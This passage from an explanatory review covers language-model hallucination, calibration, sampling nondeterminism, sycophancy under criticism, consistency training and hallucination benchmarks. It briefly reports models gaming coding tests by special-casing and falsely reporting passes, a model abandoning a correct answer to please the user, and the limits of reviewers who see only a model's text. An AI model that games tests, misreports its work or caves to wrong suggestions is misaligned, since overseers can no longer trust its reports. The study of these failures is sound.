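Approval and criticism both raised the models' stated confidence, although a person would probably become less confident after criticism. In both cases, stated confidence also became less correlated with the models' own token probabilities. The irrelevant remarks raised confidence about as much as criticism did, so the effect isn't specifically social. Extra text before the question may be enough to cause it.

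The increases were small, less than 0.4 points on the scale. Zhang and colleagues compared confidence with token probabilities here, not with whether the answers were right, so we can't tell from the table how much calibration changed. If an already overconfident model's accuracy stayed the same, higher ratings would make its calibration worse. Asking the models to report their probabilities faithfully had no significant effect on either measure, which suggests that telling a model to be well calibrated isn't enough to make it so.

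### The missing test of accuracy and calibration

Little research has tested whether telling a model it is being monitored reduces hallucination or improves calibration. The nearest evidence is Mehta's comparison, which found 43.6% accuracy without a monitoring notice and 44.1% with one. With 220 trials in each group, the true effect could be anywhere from a loss of about nine percentage points to a gain of about ten. The groups may not have contained the same questions, and every question came with a misleading hint, unlike in ordinary use.

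A proper test would ask the same model the same questions with nothing added, with a notice that it is being watched, with an irrelevant sentence, and with a plain rule such as "Do not guess." It would record the model's confidence in each answer and, as with any other constraint, distinguish better answers from more frequent abstention or hedging.

### What a reviewer can learn from the text

Even when a model is told that someone will review its answers, the reviewer may not be able to tell a true answer from an invented one. Mason and Anand (2026) argue in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* that this is unavoidable for a supervisor who sees only a model's text and has limited means of checking it.

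They imagine a user asking what a Dr Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. In one possible world, the study exists and the honest response is its conclusion. In another, there is no such study and the honest response is to abstain. If the model's behaviour depends only on the question, it behaves the same way in both worlds. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest acceptable probability of responding wrongly. Honesty in both worlds requires

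$$P(\text{right answer})\ge 1-\epsilon,\qquad P(\text{abstain})\ge 1-\epsilon$$

The model can't give the conclusion and abstain at the same time, so the probabilities of the two can't add up to more than 1. But the requirements make them add up to at least $2(1-\epsilon)$, which is more than 1 whenever $\epsilon$ is below one half. For example, if $\epsilon$ is 0.1, the model would have to give the conclusion at least 90% of the time and also abstain at least 90% of the time.

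This proof assumes the model is the same in both worlds, but if the study existed, the training text might describe it, and training would then produce a different model. The proof therefore applies only to questions for which training gave the model no clue to the answer. Closer observation wouldn't help with those questions, because the model lacks the information.

Retrieved documents could supply the missing clue, so Mason and Anand add a second argument about learning. Suppose a supervisor rewards answers but can't check an obscure claim. The same plausible sentence then earns the same reward whether it is true or invented, so training on these rewards can't teach the model to give the sentence when it is true and abstain when it is invented. A second reviewer who sees only what the first one passes on doesn't help, but a reviewer who checks the original source could.

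The conclusion depends on three assumptions: the supervisor sees only text, checking the claim takes more resources than the supervisor has, and an invented answer reads exactly like a true one. Mason and Anand exclude training in which people have as long as they need to check each answer. The third assumption often fails in practice. In their own data, invented answers tended to be longer, and length alone separated them from true ones with an AUROC of 0.63. Models can also disclose in the text what they have done. In *Truthgate*, such disclosures allowed a judge model that read only the final reports to identify all 55 false passes, while flagging 5 of 202 honest ones. A model can't make such a disclosure if it doesn't recognise that it invented its answer.

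In Mason and Anand's tests of four small open models, the models tended to state higher confidence in invented answers than in true ones (AUROC between 0.28 and 0.36, where 0.5 is chance). The questions were designed to provoke inventions, asking about made-up syndromes and conference talks that never took place, so the result may be less extreme in ordinary use.

They then measured how much a supervisor gains by checking some of the answers. The test had 200 questions, half answerable and half with no correct answer, such as questions about people who don't exist. When a check exposed an invention, the system abstained instead. One method checked the longest answers first. Another used entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

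$$H=-\sum_w p(w)\log p(w)$$

Entropy is high when many tokens seem possible and near zero when one dominates. A combined method used entropy for most questions and looked up the source when the question involved a citation. The rows for random and perfect selection below are calculated assuming that a check corrects every error it finds.

| Answers checked | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 78.2% | 80.6% | 83.1% |
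| Longest first | 79.2% | 82.8% | 87.6% |
| By entropy | 81.7% | 86.7% | 90.2% |
| By entropy, with citation lookup | 81.1% | 87.7% | 91.8% |
| Perfect selection | 85.8% | 95.8% | 100% |

Accuracy without any checks was 75.8%. Checking a random 30% of answers would raise it by about seven points, and using entropy to choose which answers to check roughly doubles that gain. Much of the improvement therefore comes from checking itself. When 10% of answers were checked, about six in ten of those chosen by entropy were wrong, compared with fewer than one in four of all answers.

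These figures apply to a test in which half the questions have no answer, so an operator would need to measure the gain again on real questions. Calculating entropy also requires token probabilities, which many providers don't supply. Mason and Anand argue that ordinary training can't easily separate entropy from correctness, but entropy can also be low when a model has firmly learned a falsehood or honestly answers "I don't know".

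The signal was reversed for citations, where the models produced invented references with lower entropy than real ones. This may be because a plausible name and year are easy to generate, while the details of a real publication are harder to recall. A supervisor who relied on entropy would check the real references first and accept the invented ones.

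## The same question asked again, reworded or challenged

A reviewer who can't check an answer against its source can still ask the question again, reword it, or object to the answer. Repetition shows how much the answer depends on chance, and rewording shows how much it depends on phrasing. An objection shows whether the model will abandon the answer, which it should do only if the answer is wrong. A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. Engineers can now make output perfectly repeatable, but the repeated answer may still be false. Training can make a model resist users' wrong suggestions, but when researchers compared four training methods in 2026, the models became about as resistant to correct suggestions.

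### Why a temperature of zero isn't enough

Language models often give different answers to the same prompt even at a sampling temperature of zero, where they should always pick the most probable token and so produce the same text. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes asking a large Qwen3 model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

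The differences start with rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits for each value, so the order of addition can change a total. With three significant digits, adding 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gives 1,000, because 1,004 rounds back to 1,000 each time. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

A server usually processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. Batch size affects the order in which the software adds numbers, so the model's token scores can change slightly with other people's traffic. If two tokens are almost tied, that can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer follows from that token. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that setting a random seed doesn't help, because a seed controls only the random draw during sampling.

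The company fixed this by making the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers then came out identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the fix raised the time for 1,000 short answers by about 62%, from 26 to 42 seconds. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, later cut this overhead to about 34%. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request that needs repeatable output also slows down every other request in its batch, and in one test throughput fell by 56%. It proposes generating text the fast way, checking it, and redoing only the parts that fail the check.

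### One hundred attempts per question

In most benchmarks, a model answers each question once, which hides this variation. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini 198 graduate-level science questions 100 times each, at temperature zero. They applied three separate standards for passing a question: being right in all 100 attempts, in at least 90, and in at least 51.

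They also tried four prompts. The standard one told the model to reply in the form "The correct answer is (insert answer here)", and another left this instruction out. The other two began with "Please answer the following question" or "I order you to answer the following question". The table gives the share of questions passed, calculated from reported differences, so its figures may be about a point off.

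| Model and prompt | All 100 right | At least 90 | At least 51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, format specified | 30% | 36% | 47% |
| GPT-4o, no format | 22% | 30% | 46% |
| GPT-4o, "Please" | 24% | 31% | 45% |
| GPT-4o, "I order you" | 22% | 33% | 49% |
| GPT-4o-mini, format specified | 30% | 33% | 39% |
| GPT-4o-mini, no format | 17% | 23% | 42% |
| GPT-4o-mini, "Please" | 15% | 24% | 43% |
| GPT-4o-mini, "I order you" | 16% | 23% | 37% |

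Whether a prompt appears to help can depend on how often a model must be right to pass a question. When the models had to be right every time, specifying a format raised the share of questions passed by about 9 percentage points for GPT-4o and 12 for GPT-4o-mini. At the 51% standard, it made no significant difference to either model. The format seems to have improved consistency, making the models always right on questions they already usually got right, without helping them solve more questions. By contrast, the fixed formats that lowered other models' accuracy mostly did so by leaving them less room to reason.

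If a model has a 95% chance of being right on each of 100 independent attempts, it will meet the 90% standard about 99% of the time, but it will meet the strictest standard, which requires all 100 answers to be right, only 0.6% of the time ($0.95^{100}$).

Meincke and colleagues report that at this standard neither model significantly beat random guessing, which they put at 25%. That baseline is unfair to the models because it fits only a guesser who picks one option for each question and sticks to it. Someone who guessed afresh each time would practically never get a four-option question right 100 times in a row.

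Politeness had large effects on single questions, but they mostly cancelled out. GPT-4o's success rate with "Please" was 61 points higher than with "I order you" on one question and 63 points lower on another. Across all the questions, the two wordings differed significantly only for GPT-4o-mini at the 51% standard, where "Please" scored 6.6 points higher. With so many comparisons, that result could be due to chance. Operators can't make use of the effects on single questions, because nobody knows in advance which wording will work better on a given question.

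Both models date from 2024, and newer ones would score higher. But whatever the model, a published accuracy is of little use to someone who needs the right answer every time, unless it was measured over repeated attempts.

### Disagreement as a warning

Variation can also be useful as a warning that a model doesn't know the answer. Semantic entropy, a measure that researchers introduced in 2023, puts a number on how widely sampled answers spread across groups with different meanings:

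$$SE=-\sum_c p(c)\ln p(c)$$

where $p(c)$ is the share of samples in group $c$. (Some versions weight the samples by their probabilities.) If ten samples all agree, the result is 0. If nine agree and one differs, it is 0.33, and if all ten differ, it is 2.3.

Grouping answers by meaning keeps the measure from counting every change of wording as uncertainty, but it is hard to do well. The usual rule groups two answers only if each implies the other. "Feynman was born in Queens" implies "Feynman was born in New York City", but the second doesn't imply the first, so a program that applies the rule strictly would count these two true statements as a disagreement.

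The more serious weakness is that semantic entropy is 0 whenever every sample gives the same answer, even if that answer is false. That is why this kind of detector failed on the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues studied in 2025.

Other constraints can make this worse. If an operator sets the temperature to zero and uses software whose output doesn't depend on batch size, every sample will be the same, so agreement is no longer evidence of anything. Preference training can have a milder effect of the same kind by sharpening the model's probabilities. An operator who wants both repeatable answers and a warning sign can show the user the answer sampled at temperature zero and sample others at a higher temperature to check it.

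### A first answer and a dissenting adviser

A question is usually repeated in the same conversation, where the model can see its earlier answer. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, separated the effect of seeing the first answer from that of receiving a contrary one. They asked Gemma 3 12B, an open model, to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, and measured its confidence using its token probabilities, after correcting their scale. They then asked it to choose again.

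On the second occasion, the prompt either displayed the model's first answer or replaced it with "xx". It also described advice from another language model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The adviser didn't exist. Its answer agreed with Gemma's, contradicted it, or was blanked out. With 2,000 questions in each condition, Gemma changed its answer this often:

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
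|---|---|---|
| Contradicts the first answer | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Blanked out | about 12% | 0% |
| Agrees with the first answer | near 0% | 0% |

Just showing the model its own answer made it much less likely to change that answer. When the advice was blank, and so added no evidence, showing the answer also raised the model's confidence in it by about 21 percentage points. This is consistent with models' higher confidence in answers labelled as their own.

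Gemma did more than copy its earlier text. In a separate test, the researchers asked it an easy question, which of two numbers was even, and sometimes showed it a wrong answer as its own. It changed that answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when they showed it the answer it had actually given.

To judge whether the model gave the advice too much weight, Kumaran and colleagues compared it with an ideal reasoner. If the model's confidence in its first answer is $p$ and a contradicting adviser is right with probability $a$, Bayes' theorem gives a new confidence of

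$$p'=\frac{p(1-a)}{p(1-a)+(1-p)a}$$

This is below one half exactly when $p$ is less than $a$. An ideal reasoner therefore changes its answer only if the adviser is more reliable than its own first judgment. Gemma changed its answer at much higher levels of confidence when its first answer was hidden.

| Stated accuracy of the adviser | Ideal reasoner switches below | Gemma usually switched below |
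|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

The adviser in the first row is right half the time, which is no better than a coin toss on a question with two options, yet Gemma usually abandoned answers in which it had as much as 75% confidence when the adviser disagreed. On average, contrary advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.6 times as far as it should have, while supporting advice moved it only 1.1 times as far. If a model is 80% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, the model's confidence should fall to 63%, but a change 2.6 times as large would take it to about 36%.

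Contrary advice had about twice the effect on Gemma that it should have had, even when the model could see its first answer and the researchers had adjusted for the boost from seeing it. Attachment to a visible answer and overreaction to contrary advice therefore work against each other, and the model can look stubborn or easily swayed depending on which is stronger. GPT-4o also showed both biases. OpenAI's o1-preview showed the first, but the researchers couldn't get the probabilities needed to test for the second.

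Despite these biases in how they use confidence, the models don't ignore it. Gemma changed its answer less often when it had been more confident. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) found that artificially raising a model's internal confidence also made it abstain less (*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*).

The "criticism" in the 2025 paper's title was only a contrary answer with a percentage attached. But a user who objects usually gives a reason, which may be a good one.

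### Right answers abandoned, wrong answers corrected

A test of how models respond to reasoned criticism must count changes from wrong to right as well as from right to wrong, because a model that never changes its answers also keeps its errors. *RAudit* (Chang and Geng, 2026) had GPT-4o criticise other models' reasoning without access to the correct answers. GPT-4o checked only whether each step supported the conclusion, and the model under test then answered again.

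The researchers took 500 school mathematics problems and added a confident hint that pointed to a wrong answer. These are the accuracies for five models, two of which were calculated from the reported differences.

| Model | No hint | Wrong hint | Wrong hint, then firm critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 92.4% | 83.6% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.2% | 90.2% | 96.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.8% | 92.6% | 95.8% |
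| GPT-4o | 97.2% | 91.6% | 94.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.4% | 95.4% | 98.0% |

In one case, Llama correctly calculated a total of 45, then wrote that it would answer 50 "to align with your suggestion". It returned to 45 after the critique pointed out the contradiction. Criticism works well here because the model has already written down the right answer.

Chang and Geng found that a polite critique worked less well and left Claude slightly below where it had started, at 94.4%. They attribute this to tone, but in their example the content differs too. The firm critique told the model to disregard the hint, while the polite one repeated the wrong figure and suggested that the model had missed a fee. Claude then invented a fee to match.

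Results were more mixed for questions about cause and effect. Each question described a situation with a trap, such as two things that occur together only because a third causes both. The strongest form of critique named the type of trap and made the model draw a causal diagram before answering. The table shows changes per 100 cases, calculated from the published accuracies and the share of right answers each model abandoned.

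| Model | Right at first | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 46.9 | 15.2 | 16.1 | +0.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.7 | 11.9 | 21.6 | +9.7 |
| GPT-4o | 51.8 | 11.6 | 9.4 | −2.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49.6 | 11.1 | 12.0 | +0.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.2 | 7.0 | 15.0 | +8.0 |

GPT-3.5's accuracy barely changed overall, but its answers switched between right and wrong on nearly a third of the cases. Only Llama and Claude gained more than the paper's margin of error. The paper gives the number of cases as 1,000, but every accuracy and net change in this test matches a whole number of cases out of 226, so the margin may be too narrow. Even with 226 cases, the gains for Llama and Claude would be unlikely to arise by chance.

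Some of the changes in *RAudit* may also have had nothing to do with the critique. Gemma changed about 12% of its answers when it couldn't see its earlier ones and received no advice. Asking the models in *RAudit* to answer again without a critique would show how often their answers change anyway.

On the causal questions, a firmer tone raised the share of right answers GPT-3.5 abandoned by 14.8 points compared with polite criticism, and it corrected no more of the wrong ones. The direction of an effect can also depend on the judge. When GPT-5.2 replaced GPT-4o as the judge of the same responses, Claude's net result changed from a gain of 30 right answers to a loss of 11. None of the tested models is newer than Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the rates may not apply to current models, but studies of those models still need to count both right answers abandoned and wrong answers corrected.

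### Training a model to ignore hints

Developers can also train a model to give the same answer with and without an irrelevant cue, such as a user's guess. The simplest method takes three steps.

1. The model answers a plain question.
2. A program adds a cue to the question, for example "I like answer A, but what do you think?"
3. Further training makes the model more likely to give its original answer to the version with the cue.

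The training loss is $-\log P(y\mid x')$, where $x'$ is the question with the cue added and $y$ is the model's own answer to the plain question $x$. The method needs no answer key, but it trains the model to repeat its own mistakes.

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) applied this to four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Afterwards the models agreed less often with a user's wrong suggestion. Their accuracy on ordinary MMLU exam questions didn't fall, and it rose slightly for the two largest Gemma models. Training on answers from the older GPT-3.5 instead of the model's own gave worse results. A second method, which makes the model's internal activations similar with and without the cue, reduced agreement about equally well. With this method, the smallest Gemma resisted the wrong suggestion on 64% of questions, up from 49%.

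Those tests used only wrong suggestions, so a model that ignored every suggestion would have done perfectly. Gupta, Zhang and Jin therefore added correct ones in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026). They trained two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, with four consistency methods, including the two above. All four made the models less likely to follow wrong suggestions of the kind used in training. Accuracy without suggestions fell by at most five percentage points on the main test.

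Training reduced the influence of correct suggestions about as much as that of wrong ones. Gupta and colleagues measured how often a wrong suggestion turned a right answer wrong and how often a correct one turned a wrong answer right. In seven of the eight combinations of model and method, the second rate fell 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as the first. In the eighth, training barely reduced the harm from wrong suggestions. Correct suggestions lost influence because a model can fully satisfy the training objective by ignoring the suggestion. Changing the target answers to reflect whether the suggestion was correct mostly weakened the training.

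The resistance also depended on where the suggestion appeared. In training, the suggestion always came before the question. When Gupta and colleagues moved it to the end of the prompt, the method based on internal activations prevented less than a tenth of the harm from wrong suggestions. After training with a reinforcement-learning method, Gemma answered "D" to 54% of questions when no answer was suggested, so its apparent resistance to suggestions of other letters was partly a preference for "D".

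Whether such training improves accuracy in use depends on how often users are right. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly on its own and follows half of the suggestions that contradict it. If users suggest the right answer 20% of the time, whether or not the model knows it, the model loses 24 right answers by following wrong suggestions and gains 4 by following correct ones, for a score of 40. Training it to ignore suggestions would restore the score to 60. If users are right 80% of the time, the model loses 6 right answers and gains 16, for a score of 70, and the same training would lower the score to 60.

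Training models for consistency could also make them more sycophantic. *Position* (2026), which argues for such training, cites an experiment in which it increased sycophancy in models that had deliberately been made sycophantic.

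## Whether fewer false statements mean more tasks completed

A model that declines more questions usually makes fewer false statements, but it doesn't complete more tasks unless a person or a tool takes over where it stops. Better knowledge or reasoning can both reduce false statements and increase the number of tasks completed. Comparisons between models seldom show whether a model made fewer false statements because it declined more questions or because its knowledge or reasoning was better. Some of the most capable models of 2026 have high hallucination rates.

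### What abstention can add

If each question is a task, the share of tasks that a model completes is its coverage times its selective accuracy:

$$\frac{r}{N}=\frac{r+w}{N}\times\frac{r}{r+w}$$

The share of tasks completed is coverage multiplied by selective accuracy. Replacing a wrong answer with an abstention lowers coverage and raises selective accuracy, but leaves their product unchanged. Replacing a right answer with an abstention lowers the product. Abstention alone therefore can't raise the share of tasks completed. In the earlier example of 100 questions, the cautious model B (55 right, 10 wrong, 35 unanswered) completes five fewer tasks than model A (60 right, 38 wrong, 2 unanswered).

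B can still be worth more. Suppose a company uses one of them to answer customers. A right answer costs nothing further, an abstention costs £6 because an employee has to answer instead, and a wrong answer costs £20 to correct.

| | Cost of wrong answers | Cost of employee's time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | £760 | £12 | £772 |
| Model B | £200 | £210 | £410 |
| Employee answers everything | £0 | £600 | £600 |

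B saves the company money, but A costs it more than using no model at all. If a wrong answer cost less than about £7, A would be cheaper than B.

These costs also determine when a model should answer. Let $h$ be the cost of handing a question over, $e$ the cost of an error and $p$ the probability that the model is right. Answering is cheaper when $(1-p)e<h$, or

$$p>1-\frac{h}{e}$$

With the company's costs, the threshold is 70%. If nobody is available to take over, $h$ is the cost of leaving the customer without an answer.

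Passing the questions a model abstains on to an employee can also increase the number of tasks completed. If the employee gets a share $q$ of these questions right, A and the employee together complete $60+2q$ tasks, and B and the employee complete $55+35q$. B's total is higher once $q$ exceeds about 15%, and if the employee gets every question right, B's total is 90 and A's is 62. The company can see which questions need attention when a model abstains, but it can't see which of A's answers are the 38 wrong ones because they look just like the right ones.

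### A chain of ten steps

Errors matter more when a model works as an agent, using software tools to carry out a task in several steps. If each of ten steps has a 95% chance of being right, and any error spoils the result, the chance of success is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%.

Suppose a program checks each step, catches 80% of the errors and never rejects a correct step. When it finds an error, it could stop the task or make the model redo the step once. With one retry, each step ends up right with probability $0.95+0.05\times0.8\times0.95=0.988$.

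| | Finished correctly | Finished with an error | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 59.9% | 40.1% | 0% |
| Check stops the task | 59.9% | 6.6% | 33.5% |
| Check triggers one retry | 88.6% | 11.4% | 0% |

Stopping cuts false completions by more than 80% but completes no additional tasks. The retry completes many more tasks, though it leaves more hidden errors than stopping.

Over-abstention compounds in the same way. If the check that stops the task also rejected 5% of correct steps, only 36% of tasks would finish correctly. The retry figure is also optimistic because it assumes a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. A model that has firmly learned a falsehood will probably repeat it, and then only an outside source will help.

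### How AA-Omniscience scores an answer

AA-Omniscience measures accuracy and hallucination on the same questions, so it can show how closely the two are related. Jackson and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, developed it. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative publications, then revised or removed ambiguous ones. For instance, it revised a question about which case addressed "remoteness of damage" in contract law to specify a Privy Council case decided in 2020.

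The models answer without documents or search. The prompt instructs them to answer only if they are confident and to prefer abstaining to being wrong, so every score reflects these instructions. Another model then grades each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or an abstention. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The grader should mark "24.8" correct, "25" partly correct and "28.0" incorrect. If the answering model says it isn't certain, the grader should count that as an abstention.

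With $c$ correct, $p$ partly correct and $i$ incorrect answers and $a$ abstentions, the three measures are

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{c}{c+p+i+a},\qquad \text{hallucination rate}=\frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

$$\text{index}=100\times\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

If $A$ is the accuracy and $H$ the hallucination rate, whose denominator leaves out correct answers, wrong answers make up $H(1-A)$ of all questions, and

$$\text{index}=100\,[A-H(1-A)]$$

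Any two of the three measures are enough to calculate the third. The table shows four models from the launch in November 2025, and its last two columns were calculated this way. Grok 4's index was just above zero.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong among all questions | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 5 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | −6 |
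| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 81% | 49% | −10 |

At launch, Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate of any model, 26%, but it gave about 22 wrong answers for every 16 right ones. Its rate was low because it declined most of the questions. A user who saw only that rate might expect most of its answers to be right.

Jackson and colleagues suggest that models like Haiku suit work with tools, because they can hand over questions they can't answer. The arithmetic partly supports this. Suppose a search tool correctly answers 80% of the questions a model hands over. Haiku and the tool would complete about 66% of the tasks, and GPT-5 and the tool about 48%, although GPT-5 alone answers more than twice as many questions correctly as Haiku. Haiku with the tool would complete more tasks than GPT-5 with the tool whenever the tool's success rate was above about 45%. But if the tool did equally well on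 all the questions, using it for everything would complete 80%, so asking Haiku first would make sense only if searches were slow or expensive.

The best model also depended on the subject. Jackson and colleagues found that Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science.

### The lowest rate and the most right answers

Jackson and colleagues report that by September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about one billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate on the original questions, at 1%. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%, and an index of 43, which implies that it got about 24% of all questions wrong and had a hallucination rate of about 73%.

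With a hallucination rate of 1%, MiniCPM5-1B gave a wrong answer to at most one question in 100, so in that sense it was much safer than Fable. But its accuracy can't have been above about 44%, or it would have led the index, where the top three scores were 44, 43 and 43. For such a small model, accuracy was probably far lower. An operator who chose a model by hallucination rate alone would still pick it over every leading model.

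Models that know equally much can have very different hallucination rates if one abstains more than the other. On *KGHaluBench*, another test of factual knowledge, two such models had rates of 30% and 59% by the benchmark's own measure.

Artificial Analysis released a new version with 3,000 questions in October 2026. The company removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, corrected others and added new ones. Most models score lower as a result, and the company warns that the new scores aren't comparable with the old ones.

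At the start of November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with a net score (the new name for the index) of 54. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46, though Fable still had the highest accuracy. The shares of right and wrong answers below are rounded, and those the page doesn't state are calculated from the published measures.

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
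|---|---|---|
| Right | 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | 5% | 22% |
| Declined or partly right | 37% | 10% |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | 69% |
| Net score | 54 | 46 |

Per 100 tasks, Fable completes about nine more than Carbon and makes about 17 more errors. If a right answer earns one point and an abstention earns none, Fable scores higher as long as each error loses less than about half a point. Artificial Analysis deducts a full point, which puts Carbon ahead.

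Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate in the new version, at 4%. It wasn't among the top three on net score, so its accuracy was at most about 49%. Of Google's two models, the one that answers fewer questions correctly therefore has the lower hallucination rate, which matches the pattern in the wider field.

A press report, *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026), gives a different figure for Carbon. According to the report, an update on 7 November put Carbon's rate at 4.2%, the lowest among models that answered at least 45% of questions correctly. Six days earlier, the benchmark's page had shown 11% for Carbon and 4% for Argon. The update may have changed Carbon's result, but it seems more likely that the report gives Argon's result as Carbon's, especially as Argon's accuracy could well be between 45% and 49%.

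Voss also describes the figure as how often the model hallucinates on factual questions, but the rate is the share of wrong answers among only the questions the model didn't answer correctly. If Carbon did have a rate of 4.2% and an accuracy of 59%, it would have answered only about 1.7% of all the questions wrongly.

### Hallucination and general capability

When they launched their index, Jackson and colleagues compared it with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which then combined ten other tests of reasoning, coding, mathematics and similar skills. They concluded that general capability didn't reliably predict either knowledge or a low hallucination rate. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on the Intelligence Index but poorly on AA-Omniscience because they guessed so often. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model, did better on AA-Omniscience than Kimi K2 Thinking and Grok 4 Fast, which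 had higher general scores.

That comparison is useful partly because none of the ten tests was AA-Omniscience. Later versions of the Intelligence Index include it, so some of the relationship between the two scores would exist only because one is part of the other. In the version that Artificial Analysis described in November 2026, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index and one minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%.

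If Fable 5.1 kept all its right answers but abstained on enough of its wrong ones to match Carbon's hallucination rate of 11%, its Intelligence Index would rise by about 2.9 points, although it would solve no more problems. By the same formula, a model that declined every question on AA-Omniscience would earn the full five points for not hallucinating. Any correlation between hallucination rates and this index should therefore exclude the points given for not hallucinating.

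Even with this built-in advantage for cautious models, a model with a high hallucination rate has ranked first. Claude Fable 5 entered the Intelligence Index in first place in June 2026. In August it also led the original AA-Omniscience, where Jackson and colleagues reported an accuracy of 65% and an index of 43, which imply a hallucination rate of about 63%. It led because it answered more questions correctly, and its wrong answers came to only 22% of all questions.

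### Agents that have to produce something

Factual questions are a narrow kind of task. Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work, measures hallucination and task success in the same runs. An agent reads the documents in a case and writes something a lawyer might need, such as a memo or a summary of a deposition. The test has 120 tasks from 24 areas of law, and each task has a list of criteria the finished work must meet.

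In the first version, an agent passed a task if it met every criterion. Artificial Analysis reported that Claude Fable 5 had the highest pass rate at launch, 14.2%. The current version adds a check against the source documents and gives no credit for work that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets all the criteria. The two versions' scores aren't comparable.

Artificial Analysis reports that the lowest rate of material hallucination in the current version is 0.03 per task, for GPT-6.2 Astra at medium effort and two other OpenAI models. At that rate, at most about 3% of an agent's tasks contain a hallucination, so removing them all could raise its pass rate by only about three percentage points. Even the leading agent failed six out of seven tasks at launch, before the check existed, so most failures probably have another cause, such as omitting something the criteria require.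 An agent that hallucinates in a large share of its tasks could improve more by removing them.

The scoring also guarantees some link between hallucination and failure, because a single material hallucination is now enough to fail a task. That makes sense for a legal document, where one invented clause can ruin the rest. But a correlation between hallucination and the pass rate wouldn't then be independent evidence that hallucination harms the work.

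Caution alone earns no points on AutomationBench-AA, a benchmark in which agents carry out office workflows in simulated business software. Artificial Analysis gives a task zero if the agent breaks any guardrail, meaning a condition that held at the start and must still hold at the end. Otherwise the score is the share of objectives completed, so an agent that does nothing scores zero even though it breaks no guardrails.

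Agents can also hallucinate in their actions, by calling a tool that doesn't exist or inventing the details that a tool needs. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) tested models on requests for which they had either no tools or only irrelevant ones. Reinforcement learning that improved a model's reasoning also made it more likely to invent or misuse a tool, roughly in step with its gains on tasks, even when the training used only mathematics. Better prompts and preference training reduced the problem but also made the models less useful. Reinforcement learning thus raised task success and hallucination together within one model, the opposite of what we would expect if hallucinating less simply meant completing more tasks.

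False reports of completion can distort the measure of success. In Ghosh's coding experiment, where no honest solution could pass the tests, a rule against special-casing cut the number of passes from 22 to 1. Someone who counted passes would have concluded that the rule made the model worse at the task.

### Comparing models and changing one

A model with more knowledge gives fewer wrong answers and also completes more tasks. Differences in knowledge could therefore produce the whole of any correlation between less hallucination and more task success across models, so such a correlation wouldn't show that reducing hallucination makes a model more successful. For example, an instruction to abstain would lower a model's hallucination rate without the increase in task success that the correlation predicts.

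Developers' announcements raise the same difficulty. In *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), OpenAI reported that GPT-5's answers, when it reasoned first and could search the web, were about 80% less likely to contain a factual error than those of its earlier model o3. GPT-5 also scored 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, against 69.1% for o3. Both comparisons are self-reported and use different prompts, and the two models differ in many ways. The results therefore show that factual accuracy and software repair both improved, but not that one improvement caused the other.

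A new version of a model can also answer more questions correctly and still hallucinate at a higher rate. On the original AA-Omniscience, accuracy rose from 65% for Claude Fable 5 to 67% for Fable 5.1, while the index stayed at 43. Wrong answers must therefore have risen too, from about 22% to 24% of all questions. As a share of the questions not answered correctly, which is the hallucination rate, they rose from about 63% to 73%, more than rounding could explain. Both versions pass some requests to another model, though, and a difference in that arrangement may have contributed.

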